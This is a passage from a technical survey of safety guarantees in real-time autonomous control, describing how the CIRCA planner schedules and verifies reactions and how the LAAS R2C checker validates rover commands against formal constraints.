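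Suppose that halting takes 0.3 seconds, and that putting the part on the table and placing it in the box take 2.7 seconds each. The three emergency actions then need 6.5 of the 30 seconds available, which leaves 23.5 seconds for waiting. If the schedule consists of the pairs for these three actions and the pair for placing a part in the box, a cycle lasts 9.2 seconds. Each emergency action may have to wait a full cycle, so the worst case is 3 × 9.2 + 6.5 = 34.1 seconds, which is too late.

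A different order solves the problem. Halting is quick, so the schedule can include it three times:

halt, table, halt, button, halt, box.

This cycle lasts 9.8 seconds. The longest interval between two halts is now 3.8 seconds, so the worst case is 3.8 + 9.8 + 9.8 + 6.5 = 29.9 seconds, just within the deadline. Placing a part in the box also runs every 9.8 seconds, which meets its limit of 11.2 seconds.

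The scheduler has no information about which reactions depend on each other, so these worst cases don't take into account that "table" comes straight after "halt" in the cycle and would normally run at once. Assuming that one action immediately enables the next would also be risky. Musliner points out that a command to halt may take effect a few milliseconds late. The arm would then still be moving when the next test runs, and the reaction would have to wait for another turn.

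This caution can make the guaranteed time much longer than the work itself. In Musliner's example, three 3-second reactions run one after another in a 9-second cycle. Each has a worst case of 12 seconds, so the guarantee for the whole sequence is 36 seconds, although the work takes only 9.

Musliner's remedy is to combine several pairs into one, which runs their tests in turn and carries out the first action whose test is true. If the tests took almost no time, the combined pair would last 3 seconds and could run every 3 seconds. Each step would then take at most 6 seconds, and the sequence at most 18 seconds. Slow tests can cancel this gain because they delay every reaction later in the list. Musliner gives an example of two pairs that fit into a schedule as separate pairs but not when combined, in either order, and did not yet have a reliable method for choosing which pairs to combine.

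### Searching 330 states out of 5,120

The planner works forwards from the starting states, adding each new state only when it finds a way to reach it, rather than building the whole graph and then pruning it. For each new state, it works out what could result from events or the passage of time. If one of the results is failure, it considers only actions fast enough to preempt the failure. It picks the most promising of these by looking a few steps ahead (four for the arm). If no action is fast enough, the planner goes back and changes an earlier choice.

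The planner also goes back if its actions form a loop in which nothing else happens. Suppose the plan is to halt the arm when the light comes on and then start it moving again. In the model, this returns the arm to a state the planner has already dealt with, where the deadline appears to be 30 seconds away. But part of that time has already passed, and a few such loops would use up the rest.

In one version of the arm's task, eleven features describe the world, and their values can be combined in 5,120 ways. Musliner and colleagues report that the planner examined 330 states to find a plan that met every control-level goal and made it possible to pack the box. Only 158 states were reachable under the finished plan. Many of the other combinations are physically impossible, such as a gripper that is both empty and holding a part. The planner never generates these because no transition leads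 to them. Others would be possible if the arm behaved differently, but the planner rules some of them out with each action it chooses.

The number of states still grows quickly with the amount of detail. The 330 states cover parts of a single shape. Musliner found that adding a second shape raised the number to 1,294, because the belt, the gripper and the table could each hold either shape. Describing parts only as "known" or "unknown", according to whether the system has a packing method for them, kept the number at 826 however many shapes there were. Too much detail may make the planner take so long that the box is never packed, but it will not make the arm unsafe.

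After choosing the actions, the planner simplifies their tests, because a shorter test reduces w. In Musliner's thesis, the planner chose to press the button in 54 different states. Checking all eleven features against 54 descriptions would be slow, so a standard program for learning decision trees looked for the features that separate these states from the other reachable ones. The resulting test checks only that the light is on and the gripper is empty. It also matches many other states, but the proof rules those out as unreachable. The simplified test therefore depends on the proof, and it could trigger the wrong action in a state missing from the model.

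Unlike the advanced controller in Simplex, the planner has to be trusted, because the same program chooses the actions and establishes that failure is unreachable. It may take any amount of time, but a bug could make it send the real-time subsystem an unsafe plan that appears to have been proved safe. A small, separate program could check the finished plan before the real-time subsystem adopts it. With 158 states, checking the plan would be much easier than finding it.

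### Frying chicken

To show what the planner gains from looking ahead, Musliner uses a problem that roboticists took from a television commercial for cooking oil. A woman is frying chicken when her child falls and has to go to hospital, so she turns off the stove before leaving. Earlier robot languages let a programmer attach a clean-up step like this to a task, to be carried out whenever the task was interrupted. But turning off the stove may be the wrong response if the interruption is a stranger with a gun.

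CIRCA's planner can derive both responses from the model. If the child is hurt, leaving the kitchen at once leads to a state where the oil may still catch fire, so the planner chooses to turn off the stove first. If the stranger may shoot before she could reach the stove, only leaving is fast enough, so the planner chooses that.

The same example exposes a weakness in CIRCA. Suppose the chicken takes five minutes to cook and the oil may catch fire after ten. The sensible plan is to wait five minutes and then turn off the stove. But cooking is a temporal transition, which the model assumes might never happen, so the planner can't count on the chicken being cooked before the oil catches fire. It therefore plans to turn off the stove immediately, which leaves the chicken raw. CIRCA can treat something as certain to happen only if it is a single action of the real-time subsystem. Making "cook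 for five minutes" such an action wouldn't help, because the subsystem can't interrupt an action once it has started, so it couldn't respond to the child or the stranger until the chicken was done.

### Fitting the reactions into a cycle

Long actions also make scheduling harder. If one pair takes 4 seconds and must run every 10 seconds, no other pair may take more than 6 seconds, however rarely it has to run.

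The planner must allow for this when it divides up the waiting time in a sequence such as halt, table, button. The original rule gave each pair a share proportional to the pair's length. Musliner and colleagues show that this fails for two pairs that take 10 and 100 milliseconds, with a common deadline of 500. The short pair receives a period of 35 milliseconds, which it cannot keep while the long pair is running. The corrected rule first gives every pair a period as long as the longest pair, then divides what remains. The periods become 117 and 272 milliseconds, and the two pairs can alternate.

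The scheduler builds the cycle by simulation. At each step it finds the pair with the nearest deadline, but runs another pair first if there is time. Suppose pair A takes 4 seconds and must run every 10 seconds, while pair B takes 5 seconds and must run every 50. Always choosing the nearest deadline would produce eleven runs of A followed by one of B. Using the spare time produces the much shorter cycle B, A, which also meets both requirements.

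Across hundreds of variations of the arm's task, Musliner's scheduler either found a short cycle very quickly or soon determined that none was possible. Most cycles contained 15 to 35 runs, and the scheduler produced them in well under a minute. If the scheduler fails, the planner has to choose different actions or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Changing plans safely

A new plan is safe only if it takes over in a state it covers. Musliner therefore requires the old and new safely-controlled sets to overlap. If a mobile robot has one plan for a corridor and another for the room beyond, both might cover the state "halted at the doorway". The robot stops there under the corridor plan, then switches to the room plan and moves on.

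No event can be allowed to lead from the shared state to a state that the new plan doesn't cover, because the event might happen just as the plans change. If the passage of time could return the system to states that only the old plan covers, the new plan must preempt that change too. The handover is usually simple for the arm. A plan that adds a packing method for triangles still covers every situation that the old plan covered, so it can take over at any time.

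The real-time subsystem stores the new plan alongside the one it is running. A test-action pair in the old plan checks whether the new plan has fully arrived and whether the system is in a suitable state. If so, the subsystem switches to the new cycle. The switch takes a short, predictable time. If the planner never finishes the new plan, the subsystem keeps running the old one.

### Predictive sufficiency

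Each test-action pair reads its sensors before it acts, and the world may change in between. The pair that places a rectangle in the box may finish 2.7 seconds after checking the gripper. This delay does little harm if the part is still there, but it could be fatal in other tasks.

Musliner and colleagues give the example of a program that demolishes a building. Sensors on the doors establish that nobody is inside, and the program then sets off the explosives. Someone could walk in just after the check. Faster sensors would shorten the time between the check and the explosion but not eliminate it.

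The program needs a reading that will stay true until the action is over. Musliner and colleagues call this property predictive sufficiency. In this case, the designer could put a ring of sensors some distance from the building. If nobody is inside the ring at the time of the check, anyone outside must cover that distance before reaching the building. Suppose the explosion follows at most 2 seconds after the check and nobody can run faster than 10 m/s. The ring must then be more than 20 m from the walls. A passively safe robot uses the same calculation when it leaves room for the distance a person can cover while the robot brakes.

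Musliner also applies the idea to a vehicle at a traffic light. If the light always stays yellow for at least 5 seconds before it turns red, a camera image of a green light guarantees that the light will not be red for 5 seconds after the camera takes the image. If the vehicle can process the image and cross within that time, it will never be in the junction on red. If it needs 7 seconds, it could wait until it sees the light turn green, provided that green and yellow together always last more than 7 seconds.

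In both examples, the extra information comes from a limit on how fast the world can change. CIRCA cannot work out such limits or detect that one is missing. The designer must ensure that every reading stays valid for long enough, and if the designer forgets the person at the door, the planner will prove a dangerous plan safe.

### Reliable actions and somewhere to wait

The sensors must also be able to distinguish any two situations that require different actions, but they don't need to track everything. While the arm is dealing with the emergency light, it may not register that a new part has arrived on the belt. This is harmless because the planner has already shown that the arm will still reach the part in time when this happens.

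The guarantee assumes that the basic actions work every time. The proof shows that the arm will start pressing the button soon enough, but not that the button will respond or that the gripper will let go of a part. If a single attempt may fail, the designer can define the action as several attempts, but w then has to cover all of them. Allowing for one failure of a 3.5-second press would double w to 7 seconds and reduce the longest permitted period from 26.5 to 23 seconds. The guarantee would still require that at least one of the two presses always works.

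Finally, the system needs a situation in which it can wait safely with a limited set of reactions. A mobile robot can stop, provided it is safe to stay where it is. The arm can put unfamiliar parts on the table and stop the belt once the table is full. If the belt could not be stopped, the planner would have a hard deadline because the table would eventually fill.

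## CIRCA when its model is incomplete or its resources run short

CIRCA's planner proves that its reactions prevent every failure in its model, but the proof does not cover events the model leaves out. If an aircraft model has no event in which the landing gear retracts by itself, the planner can prove a landing plan safe even though the aircraft may still land on its belly.

CIRCA's developers accept this objection. *Building a Plan with Real-Time Execution Guarantees* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996) says that the guarantee no longer holds if an event is missing from the model or misdescribed, or if a sensor or actuator fails, and that a complete model is virtually impossible. They therefore have the system detect when it has left the situations its plan covers and then write a new plan. They also let the planner ignore very unlikely situations, which relaxes the guarantee from 100% to,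 in their example, 99.99%. For a ten-hour mission, a failure probability of one in 10,000 would be 100,000 times the limit that Butler and Finelli considered.

### States outside the plan

Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, describe how the detection works. Some situations are beyond its reach, because the model has no feature that would distinguish them. If no feature describes ice on the wings, no test can look for it. CIRCA looks for the following kinds of state:

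- In a dead-end state, the plan keeps the system safe but has no way to reach the goal.
- A removed state is one that the planner knew could occur but left out because the schedule had no room for the reactions it needed.
- An imminent-failure state is one that the plan treats as unreachable, and from which a single known process leads to failure.

A system with limited sensors won't detect an unexpected state unless its program tests for it. So after finishing a plan, the planner adds test-action pairs to detect these states, and they need time in the cycle like any other reaction.

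To write the tests, the planner lists the states of each kind. It finds dead ends by following the transitions from each state and checking whether any path reaches the goal. It finds removed states by restoring the transitions it had left out and following them. For imminent-failure states, it lists every state in which a known process could cause failure, then excludes those the plan already covers. The decision-tree program that simplifies the planner's other tests then turns each list into a short test. If the gear is down in every expected state, the test can be as short as "the gear is up".

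The last list is reliable only if the designer has modelled every process that leads directly to failure. The model can omit whatever retracts the landing gear, but it must include that landing without gear is a crash. The list can also become very long, so Atkins and Durfee hoped to work from a random sample of it, which would make the test less accurate.

### Replanning in the air

When one of these tests is true, the real-time subsystem sends all its sensor readings to the planner, which picks a subgoal that suits the new situation. The aircraft keeps flying while the planner works, so the planner also finds every state that the old reactions could lead to before the new plan is ready. The new plan has to be safe to start in any of those states.

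In a state that the old plan doesn't cover, that plan no longer guarantees safety while the planner works, so planning has a deadline. An aircraft 1,000 feet up and descending at 500 feet per minute has less than two minutes to get a new plan and start climbing. Atkins and Durfee assumed that the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway for the plan to arrive in time. They call the response "coincidentally real-time", a term that Musliner, Hendler and colleagues had applied to earlier planners. Atkins and Durfee suggest either limiting the planning time or preparing emergency reactions in advance.

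They tested the method on a simulated F-16 flying a circuit around an airport. In each of seven runs, the landing gear unexpectedly went up just after the aircraft began its final approach. They changed the model between runs to produce each kind of state.

| Run | Gear failure in the model? | Action to lower the gear? | Detected as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | not relevant | no tests | landed without gear, crashed |
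| 2 | yes | not relevant | no tests | flew straight on until out of fuel, crashed |
| 3 | yes | no | dead end | circled until out of fuel, crashed |
| 4 | yes | no | dead end | gear came down by itself while circling, landed |
| 5 | yes | yes | dead end | lowered the gear, landed |
| 6 | yes, but unlikely | yes, but slow | removed | lowered the gear, landed |
| 7 | no | yes | imminent failure | lowered the gear, landed |

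Run 7 is the most direct evidence against the original objection, because the system recovered from an event that its model did not contain. It could do so only because the model included both the danger of landing without gear and an action that lowers the gear. Runs 3 and 4 had the same set-up, and their outcomes differed only by chance.

The model in Run 2 has another gap, because the features that Atkins and Durfee list don't include fuel. The plan kept the aircraft in the air, which was safe according to the model but would really be safe only until the fuel ran out.

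Seven runs show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would save an aircraft. The team got similar results when another aircraft was on a collision course. They could not test extreme flight attitudes because the simple controller that moved the simulated aircraft's controls could not handle them.

### Dropping the least likely dangers

Run 6 needed a removed state because the scheduler could not fit the slow gear-lowering action among the other landing reactions. The original CIRCA could detect that it had too many reactions to schedule, but it had no formal rule for using probability to decide which to give up. *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 2013; first presented in 1996) supplies such a rule. Its example is an aircraft flying into a tornado. This is possible, but the aircraft might lose any part and end up pointing in any direction,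 so even listing the consequences would be hard.

In this version, the designer gives each event or process a probability that depends on how long the system has been in a state. After a traffic alarm, for instance, a collision is most likely right away and becomes less likely as the other aircraft passes. An action now preempts a failure if it takes effect before the failure's probability reaches a small threshold.

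The planner uses these figures to estimate how likely each state is. Suppose a state has a probability of 0.2, and there is a 10% chance that traffic appears before the planned action's deadline. The state with traffic gets a probability of 0.02, and the state that follows the action gets the remaining 0.18. If the action is optional and runs only when there is spare time, the planner gives the state that follows it half the remainder, 0.09, because the action may never run.

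The planner begins with a probability cutoff chosen by the designer. If the scheduler can't fit all the reactions, the planner raises the cutoff, removes the states below it, and drops the reactions that only those states needed. It repeats this until the remaining reactions fit. If scheduling fails even when only likely events remain, the real-time subsystem keeps running its previous plan, which should be safe but may never reach the goal.

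In the flight simulator, allowing the gear to fail at any moment doubled the number of states. A suitable cutoff removed the extra states, which made planning much easier. On one leg of the circuit, the old planner might choose either a direct route or a detour past two more waypoints, depending on its search order. The new planner reliably chose the direct route, which was more likely to succeed.

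The rule ignores how quickly a state leads to disaster, although the team hoped to add this later. It can also miss a danger that has many rare causes. If ten states each have a probability of 0.0005 and all lead to the same danger, the danger has a probability of 0.005. A cutoff of 0.001 removes all ten states, so the planner never examines the danger. The probability estimates can also be too low, because the planner doesn't update a state it has already examined when it later finds another way to get there. Atkins and colleagues point out that this error never makes an estimate too high, but an estimate that is too low can make the rule discard a state whose true probability is above the cutoff.

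Musliner, by then at Honeywell, took the opposite position. In *Planning for Murphy's Law*, Musliner and Krebsbach (1996) argue that degrees of uncertainty hardly matter when a failure is catastrophic, and that the planner should assume anything bad that can happen will happen at the worst possible time. Their CIRCA let an action have several possible outcomes, such as a gripper either holding a part or dropping it, and required the plan to be safe after each one. It no longer had to assume that basic actions always work, but the designer had to list the ways they could fail. The extra outcomes also add states and reactions, so the schedule fills up sooner.

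Honeywell's researchers later adopted probabilities too. In their retrospective, *The Evolution of CIRCA, a Theory-Based AI Architecture with Real-Time Performance Guarantees*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues (2008) write that they added probabilistic versions as the limitations of full guarantees became clear. Worst-case planning is the better policy while every reaction fits within the available resources. When some reactions must be dropped, a planner without probabilities has less information for choosing which ones.

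### Checking every plan with a model checker

Before that change, Honeywell looked for ways to reduce the planner's work while keeping the guarantee. *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) describes a planner that starts with almost no detail and adds more only where a decision requires it. For the robot arm with the emergency light, it first divides the world into "light off" and "light on". Pressing the button requires an empty gripper, so the planner splits "light on" according to whether the gripper holds a part, but leaves "light off" whole. The proof remains valid because the planner treats an event as possible in a merged state if it is possible in any of the situations the state contains.

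Timing was harder to simplify. The time left before a failure depends on how the system reached its present state, but the planner cautiously used a single limit for each state, whatever the route. This caution is one likely reason the planner rejected a fairly large class of safe plans, a limitation that Musliner, Krebsbach and colleagues (1998) acknowledge in *Issues in Distributed Planning for Real-Time Control*. Recording elapsed times in the states would create far too many states. With four processes that each take up to 30 seconds, counted in whole seconds, each state could split into 30⁴, or 810,000.

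The team instead translated each plan into a timed automaton, a graph of states with clocks that advance together but can be reset separately. Each process has its own clock. A program called a model checker then exhaustively searches the graph for any path that leads to failure. In preliminary tests with Kronos, an existing checker, the planner could build and verify plans of the kind it used to reject.

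In *Guiding Planner Backjumping Using Verifier Traces* (2004), Goldman, Pelican and Musliner ran a faster, specialised checker after every choice of action. While the plan is unfinished, the checker treats any state without a chosen action as safe, so any failure it finds is caused by the choices already made. Once the planner has dealt with every reachable state, the same check covers the whole plan.

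When the checker finds a failure, it returns the path to it, and the planner uses this path to decide which choice to revise. Suppose the planner has chosen actions for states 1, 2 and 3, then finds that no action in state 4 is fast enough to prevent a failure. The system can enter state 4 only from state 1. Changing the actions in states 2 and 3 would not help, so the planner returns directly to state 1 and looks for an action that keeps the system out of state 4. Goldman and colleagues prove that these jumps never skip a valid plan, and they report substantial savings on difficult problems.

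The checker also makes CIRCA less dependent on its planner being correct. An unsafe plan would get through only if the checker missed the planner's mistake or the translation into a timed automaton hid it. *HyCIRCA* (Goldman, Bryce and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US Air Force, continued this work on formal synthesis and verification.

### Choosing which plan to improve

A robot arm can stop its conveyor belt while the planner works, but an aircraft on a mission reaches the next stage whether or not a plan is ready. Deciding how to use the limited planning time is called deliberation scheduling. *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003) describes a program, added above the planner, that decides which stage to plan for next and which threats and goals that plan should cover.

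An experiment compared three strategies on simulated unmanned aircraft flying the same mission of take-off, approach, attack and return. Three types of missile might threaten the aircraft after take-off, and the attack and return stages each had a target to destroy. Planning for every threat and goal would have taken longer than the mission allowed. Each aircraft took off as soon as it had a simple take-off plan and made the rest of its plans in flight.

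| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortest planning problem first | survived, but destroyed neither target |
| Largest expected gain first | shot down during the attack |
| Largest expected gain, discounted for delay | survived and destroyed both targets |

The first aircraft rated plans only by how long they would take to generate, and it sometimes replaced a plan that would have destroyed a target by one that would not. The second was planning for the valuable target in the return stage when a missile arrived, and it had no defence against that missile.

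Discounting corrects the second mistake by giving less weight to later gains. Suppose a missile defence is worth 30 points and the aircraft needs it in 20 seconds, while a plan for a target two minutes away is worth 50. Without discounting, the planner works on the target first. If a gain loses half its value for every minute of delay, the defence is worth about 24 points and the target plan 12.5, so the planner works on the defence first and still has time to plan for the target.

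Musliner and colleagues built the mission to show that the strategies could produce very different results, so it doesn't establish how often discounting does better. The successful aircraft also benefited from facing only one of the missile types. This version's guarantee covers only the threats in the current plan, so a missile of another type could have destroyed the aircraft even if all its reactions had met their deadlines.

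### Guarantees that span two machines

Another way to cover more threats is to divide them among several machines. *Building Coordinated Real-Time Control Plans* (Musliner, Pelican and Krebsbach, 2002) describes two satellites, one with a wide-angle infrared sensor and the other with a high-resolution camera. When the first detects an event on the ground, the second must photograph it within 500 milliseconds of the event's start, and taking the photograph can take up to 300 milliseconds.

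A single satellite with both instruments would have to check for events at least every 200 milliseconds. With two satellites, the designer splits the deadline between them. In the example, the camera satellite must take a photograph within 400 milliseconds of being notified, so it has to check for messages at least every 100. That leaves the sensor satellite 100 milliseconds to detect the event and send the message. Sending takes 10, so it must check for events at least every 90. If the message took another 40 milliseconds to arrive, that interval would fall to 50.

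Each satellite has its own planner, which models the other's promise as part of the world. In the sensor satellite's model, a photograph always follows a message after 250 to 400 milliseconds. In the camera satellite's model, a message may arrive at any moment, and failure follows 400 milliseconds later unless the camera satellite acts.

The photograph is modeled as a new kind of transition, which has a maximum delay as well as a minimum. A maximum delay for cooking would also let CIRCA finish frying the chicken before turning off the stove.

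Neither planner checks the combined system, so the joint guarantee depends on the two time limits adding up correctly and on every message arriving. The team implemented the negotiation between planners and the messages between running plans, but the satellites were only a worked example. Making the camera slightly more realistic, by requiring it to be aligned before use, increased the number of states in its satellite's plan from two to ten. Musliner and colleagues left open how the machines should divide a deadline. The best split depends on how busy each machine's schedule is, which the other machine doesn't know, so the team proposed that the machines negotiate the split in several rounds.

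## The LAAS request checker

On the robots of LAAS in Toulouse, a small program called the Requests and Resources Checker (R2C) tests each command from the planner when it arrives. R2C, which Félix Ingrand and Frédéric Py presented in 2002, uses a description of the states the robot must never be in, such as driving with the drill in the ground. The planner sends commands without proving them safe, whereas CIRCA's planner has to prove a plan safe before the machine may run it.

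### Three levels

At the top, the decisional level contains a planner called IxTeT and an executive, the program that carries out the plan. IxTeT plans the whole mission and decides when each task starts. The executive picks a ready-made procedure for the task and turns it into requests. If that procedure fails, the executive tries another. *Architectures Logicielles pour la Robotique Autonome* (Ingrand, 2003) gives the example of a robot that takes a picture with its spare camera after the main one fails. IxTeT has to repair the plan only if every applicable procedure fails or the task runs out of time.

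The functional layer, at the bottom, consists of modules, each of which handles a sensor, a set of motors or a calculation. On the outdoor rover Dala, one module reads the laser, another builds a map of obstacles, a third chooses a speed and direction, and a fourth controls the wheels. The module that chooses the speed and direction offers five services. Three set parameters, one called GoTo starts a drive to a target, and one stops the drive. When a service ends, the module reports whether it succeeded, failed or was interrupted.

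R2C makes up the execution control level in between:

- Requests: IxTeT → executive → R2C → module → motors and sensors
- Reports: module → R2C → executive → IxTeT

It also checks the requests that modules send to each other.

Ingrand acknowledges that the robot could run without the middle level. The argument for it is that even a correctly designed planner produces plans that are valid only for its description of the robot and its estimate of the current state. If the description omits the fact that the rover must stand still while transmitting, the planner may schedule a drive during a transmission. The modules can't catch this mistake because each one interrupts only its own incompatible services when a new one starts, and the wheel module has no information about the antenna.

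### KHEOPS, the first checker

The 1998 version of the architecture used KHEOPS, a system that checks rules of the form "if these conditions are true, take this action". Each condition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the drill is down".

A program that works through such rules one at a time may have to start again whenever an action makes another condition true. As Bensalem and colleagues explain, KHEOPS instead builds a decision tree from the rules. Suppose one rule rejects a drive request if the drill is down, and another rejects it if the antenna is transmitting. The tree first tests whether the request is for a drive, then whether the drill is down, then whether the antenna is transmitting. A check takes at most three tests, and in general the longest branch determines the worst-case execution time.

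A tree can get very large because the same questions may appear on many branches. With 20 independent conditions, it can have over a million branches. R2C uses a more compact structure.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Dala is transmitting to an orbiter when the executive requests GoTo, and a constraint forbids driving during a transmission.

R2C keeps a record of the running services and the resources they use. From this record it works out that starting GoTo would put the rover in the state "transmitting and driving". It then checks this state against the constraints, which forbid it. R2C can either reject GoTo or stop the transmission so that GoTo can start. The better choice depends on the mission. A rover that can reach its orbiter for only ten minutes a day should finish transmitting, whereas one on a crumbling slope should drive.

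If R2C rejects the request, it reports the rejection to the executive, which can try another procedure or leave IxTeT to change the plan. Durand, Godary-Dejean and colleagues describe the same division of work in *Using Adaptive Control Architecture to enhance Autonomous Mobile Robot Reliability*, in which R2C detects erroneous requests and adverse situations, and IxTeT replans.

Stopping the transmission takes longer. Services consist of short pieces of code that the system can't interrupt, so a stop takes effect only when the current piece ends. Gallien, Gargouri and colleagues write in *D'une approche modulaire à une approche orientée composant* that the service then frees its resources and sends a final report. GoTo can start safely only after that report, because the antenna may still be in use until then. If the longest piece of code takes 0.4 seconds and freeing the resources takes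 0.1, GoTo may have to wait half a second, however quickly R2C works. The same delay matters more when GoTo is the service being stopped, because a rover moving at 1 m/s would cover half a metre before it began to brake.

When the drive ends, R2C updates its record before it passes the report to the executive. If it passed the report on first, the executive might request drilling while R2C's record still showed the rover as driving, and R2C would reject a safe request.

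An idle rover may drive or drill, but not both at once. If requests for both arrive together, the checker also has to count GoTo as running as soon as it accepts that request, even if the wheels haven't moved yet, and then check the request to drill.

### The GoTo constraint

Developers write the constraints in a language called ExoGEN. One published example covers how the rover tracks its position while driving. The rover can use GPS or stereo localization, which estimates its movement by comparing successive pairs of camera images. The constraint forbids driving with stereo localization if stereo is not running, and driving with GPS if reception is below 10%.

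Let G mean that the rover is driving, S that it uses stereo localization (and otherwise GPS), R that stereo is running, and W that GPS reception is below 10%. The forbidden states are those in which

G and ((S and not R) or (not S and W)).

A compiler turns the constraints into a structure like an ordered binary decision diagram. This is a decision tree that asks its questions in a fixed order, skips those that can't affect the answer, and stores identical parts only once. For the GoTo constraint, the diagram comes down to four questions:

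1. Is the rover driving, or would it be? If not, the state is permitted. If so, go to 2.
2. Does the drive use stereo localization? If so, go to 3. If not, go to 4.
3. Is stereo running? If so, the state is permitted. If not, it is forbidden.
4. Is GPS reception below 10%? If so, the state is forbidden. If not, it is permitted.

The four facts have 16 combinations, four of which are forbidden. A full tree would contain 15 questions, but the diagram has four, and each check uses at most three.

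The constraint covers more than the moment at which a drive begins:

| Before | Event | State that would result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| parked, stereo running | request for GoTo on stereo | permitted | pass the request |
| parked, stereo off | request for GoTo on stereo | forbidden | reject the request |
| driving on stereo | request to stop stereo | forbidden | reject the request, or stop GoTo first |
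| driving on GPS | reception falls from 30% to 5% | forbidden | stop GoTo |

The last row has no request to reject, so a checker that could only reject requests would let the rover keep driving without a reliable position.

A single threshold can also cause chatter if reception varies between 8% and 12%. A developer could prevent this with a second constraint that requires, say, 20% reception to start a drive, while leaving 10% as the limit for continuing one.

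### Why the check takes a bounded time

Because the order of the questions is fixed, no path through the diagram repeats one. A diagram over n yes-or-no facts therefore needs at most n questions for any state. Forty facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations, but a check takes at most 40 questions, or 40 microseconds if each question takes one microsecond. Unlike a planner, the checker only looks up a single state, so R2C can work under the hard deadlines that Ingrand says this level requires.

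The compiler does the heavy computation before the robot starts. The size of the diagram can depend greatly on how the compiler orders the questions. Suppose there are ten pairs of services, and the two services in a pair must never run together. If the questions about each pair are kept together, the diagram contains 20 questions. If the questions about the first member of every pair come before those about the second members, the diagram has to record which first members were running, and it contains 2,046. Both versions need at most 20 questions per check, so a bad order uses more memory but doesn't endanger the deadline. A developer will also find out that a diagram is too large while the robot is still in the laboratory.

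### Tests on the LAAS robots

The developers tested R2C on their own mobile robots. While the robots were running, it caught design errors in the decisional level that would otherwise have had disastrous consequences. This supports Ingrand's argument for a middle level, because the planning software sent dangerous requests even though specialists had built it.

It is weaker evidence about how much R2C would miss, because R2C catches only errors that violate a constraint somebody wrote. To estimate how many dangerous requests would get through, the team would need errors chosen by people who hadn't seen the constraints, much as the lunar rover team used malicious drivers. A count of the safe requests R2C rejects would be just as useful, since every needless rejection wastes mission time.

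By 2003 the architecture ran on seven LAAS robots and two NASA robots, and about 60 of its more than 100 registered modules were in active use. A tool called GenoM generates every module from the same template, so requests and reports have the same form on every robot. This makes the checker easier to move to a new robot, although someone still has to write the constraints.

### Constraints that nobody wrote

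R2C passes any request that no constraint forbids. Ingrand writes in *LAAS architecture* that the operator supplies the model of permitted and forbidden states, so the protection is only as complete as that model. Dala has at least 14 modules, which form 91 pairs. If each module offered five services, there would be 2,275 pairs of services from different modules. Most of these pairs are harmless, but somebody has to identify the ones that aren't, and a new module with five services would add 350 more.

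The executive makes gaps in the list more dangerous because it keeps trying procedures until one works. Suppose R2C rejects GoTo on stereo and then GoTo on GPS. The executive then tries a third procedure, which sends a speed directly to the wheel module. If the constraint covers only GoTo, this request passes and the rover drives without a position estimate. Wan and colleagues' warning about planners that retry applies here, even though R2C always gives the same answer for the same state. The developer can close this gap by constraining the dangerous condition, "the wheels are turning", rather than one of the requests that cause it.

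Constraints can also be too strict in combination. Suppose that driving on stereo requires the stereo module, driving in the cold requires the heater, and the battery can't power both. Each constraint is reasonable, but on a cold day the rover can never drive on stereo. A developer can detect this in advance by checking whether the diagram permits any state in which the rover drives on stereo in the cold. R2C's developers suggested that, before the robot runs, the same approach could also be used to check properties that involve the order of events.

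Even a complete list of forbidden states doesn't exclude permitted states from which the rover can't recover. If the battery must never fall below 10%, a GoTo request at 12% leads to a permitted state, but the rover may need 20% to get back to its charger. R2C doesn't predict this, so the developer has to build the recoverable region into the constraint, for example by forbidding drives away from the charger below 35%. ExoGEN developers choose this margin by judgement, whereas Simplex designers calculate it by analysing the backup controller.

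### What happens inside a module

Gallien and colleagues point out that R2C controls the modules' services and the interactions between them, but not what a module does internally. If the stereo module is running but has been stuck on the same pair of pictures for ten seconds, the GoTo constraint is still satisfied. At 0.5 m/s, the rover would have driven 5 m in that time without a new position estimate.

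Much of the robot's data also bypasses the checker. Each module publishes its results in a shared data area that other modules read directly. During a drive, the navigation module keeps writing a desired speed there, and the wheel module reads it periodically. R2C approved the GoTo request that started this exchange, but it doesn't check the speeds. If a bug doubled them, the wrong speeds would reach the wheels without any new request for R2C to check. The rover therefore also needs a reflex that stops it in front of obstacles.

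Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues explain in *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots* that R2C has this limitation because it was added on top of existing modules. They replaced it completely with a finer-grained controller generated from formal models of the modules' internal steps.

### Two records of the same robot

R2C builds its record of the modules' state from requests and reports, so the record can be wrong. If a module crashes without sending a report, R2C still lists its service as running.

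If a module has crashed but R2C still lists its service as running, the error is safe under a constraint that forbids the service and unsafe under one that requires it. If the antenna module has crashed, R2C will reject drives because it still lists a transmission as running. This wastes time but damages nothing. If the stereo module has crashed, R2C will accept a drive that relies on stereo localization because it still lists stereo as running.

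Ingrand reports that one of the most critical problems on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe arose because its reactive planner and its diagnosis system used inconsistent models. Some of the engineers who worked on the probe's planner concluded that a robot's components should use consistent and, if possible, similar models. They designed IDEA, an architecture in which every component, from the mission planner down to a functional module, plans with the same kind of model.

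There is a case, however, for keeping a safety layer's model separate from the planner's. R2C caught the planner's design errors because its constraints did not come from the planner's description of the robot. If both had shared a description that omitted the need to stand still while transmitting, the planner would have scheduled the drive and R2C would have approved it. The constraints should therefore be independent of the planner, but the record of what is running should match the modules as closely as possible.

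A designer could improve the match by having each module send a short message at regular intervals while a service is running. If the messages stop, the checker can mark the service as "unknown" and look up two states, one with the service running and one without it. It would reject the request if either state is forbidden. A silent antenna module would then block drives, and so would a silent stereo module if the drive relied on it. With k unknown services, the checker would have to look up as many as 2^k states, so five silent modules with one service each could require 32 lookups instead of one.

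## LAAS robot control layers generated from formal models

R2C, the LAAS request checker, keeps its own record of which services are running, and this record can be wrong. Its successor needs no separate record. LAAS and the Grenoble laboratory Verimag translated the robot's modules into a single formal model that runs the robot and can be analysed before the robot moves.

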